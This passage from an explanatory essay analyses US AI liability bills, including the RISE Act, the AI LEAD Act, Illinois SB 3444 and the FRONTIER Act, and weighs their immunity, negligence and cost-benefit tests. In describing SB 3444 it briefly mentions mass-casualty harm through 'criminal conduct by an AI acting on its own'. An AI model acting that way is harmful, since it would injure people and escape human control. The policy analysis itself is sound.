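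The small aircraft study gives the bill some support, because a professional who knows that the developer won't pay may check the output more carefully, though this helps only with errors that a careful professional can catch. The bill would be easier to defend if it also required developers to repair known faults when the repair costs less than the harm it prevents. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, months after it was supposed to take effect, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

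### The AI LEAD Act's product liability rules

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would increase AI developers' liability. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the argument over whether software like ChatGPT is a product. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings. It would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if it had taken all possible care. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could keep or pass stronger protections.

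Even this bill would not make developers pay for all the harm their products cause. Someone suing over a careless design would normally have to prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. The maker in the table has taken every reasonable precaution, so it would probably win such a case and stay in business. The bill is less clear about whether the strict liability claim requires the same proof. If courts decided that it doesn't, the maker would be more likely to lose.

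The bill doesn't directly address a product's social value, so social value would matter mainly when a court decides whether an alternative design is reasonable. Following safety regulations would count in the developer's favor but wouldn't guarantee that it wins. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as introduced, with no further progress.

### Illinois SB 3444 and harm to a hundred people

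The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would shield the developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model causes or materially enables through weapons of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by an AI acting on its own. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

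To qualify for immunity, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on its tests. The protocol has to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could keep its immunity by following a weak protocol, unless the protocol's weakness amounted to recklessness.

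Oddly, the bill's shield would also remove liability for the worst disasters and leave it in place for smaller ones. Suppose a negligent developer's model helps someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon. At $5 million per death, the developer could owe $495 million, but it would owe nothing if the weapon killed 100.

Its supporters could reply that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. But that is a reason to add compulsory insurance or a safety regulator, as the nuclear scheme does, rather than remove existing liability. They could also say that the promise of immunity would persuade developers to publish their protocols, but Illinois has since shown that it doesn't need to offer immunity in exchange.

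The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. It had gone no further by June. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The law doesn't let injured people sue for violations of its own rules, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but that is very different from taking away a negligence claim they already have.

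### Federal limits on state law

Congress could do more for AI companies than any state by overriding state liability law. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking for something that might amount to this. The framework, which is not binding, warns against "open-ended liability" (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). It also says states should not be allowed to penalize developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully (Steptoe, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*).

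The law firm Alston & Bird considers it unclear how far the proposal would affect state liability law. If ordering a company to pay damages counts as penalizing it, the proposal could end the lawsuit by Tiru Chabba's widow, however little the precaution OpenAI left out would have cost. The proposal would then give companies full immunity for harm by malicious users. The case for relief is weak here because a killer can seldom pay his victim's family.

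Members of Congress have mostly been more cautious. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says a June draft of the Great American AI Act would keep product liability claims and other remedies under state common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The draft's limits on state AI laws would expire after three years. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would override state rules on catastrophic risk but not the common law, according to National Law Review. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* quotes the clause that protects "generally applicable law", though some parts of the bill would override conflicting state rules.

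The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefit a year and $400 million of expected catastrophic harm, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the harm to $100 million. The model would be acceptable without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed the expected harm. This test repeats the error of weighing a product's total value against one precaution. Congress could correct it by also requiring every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs, counting any lost benefit as a cost.

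The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that generally applicable laws would survive, so injured people could presumably still sue for negligence. A developer would then tell the jury that an outside organization had approved its safeguards. If the approval meant only that the model does more good than harm, it would be weak evidence of whether the developer had left out a cheap precaution. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on July 23 and was still pending there in September.

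Senate leaders have discussed another bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" included ordinary negligence claims. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

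The RISE Act and SB 3444 offer immunity without requiring a developer to show that its product benefits people who don't pay for it, or that the product would leave the market without immunity. A legislator could add both requirements to either bill. She could also make immunity depend on the developer taking every worthwhile precaution, require insurance or a fund for people who are still injured, and end the immunity after three years unless the developer shows again that it meets the requirements.
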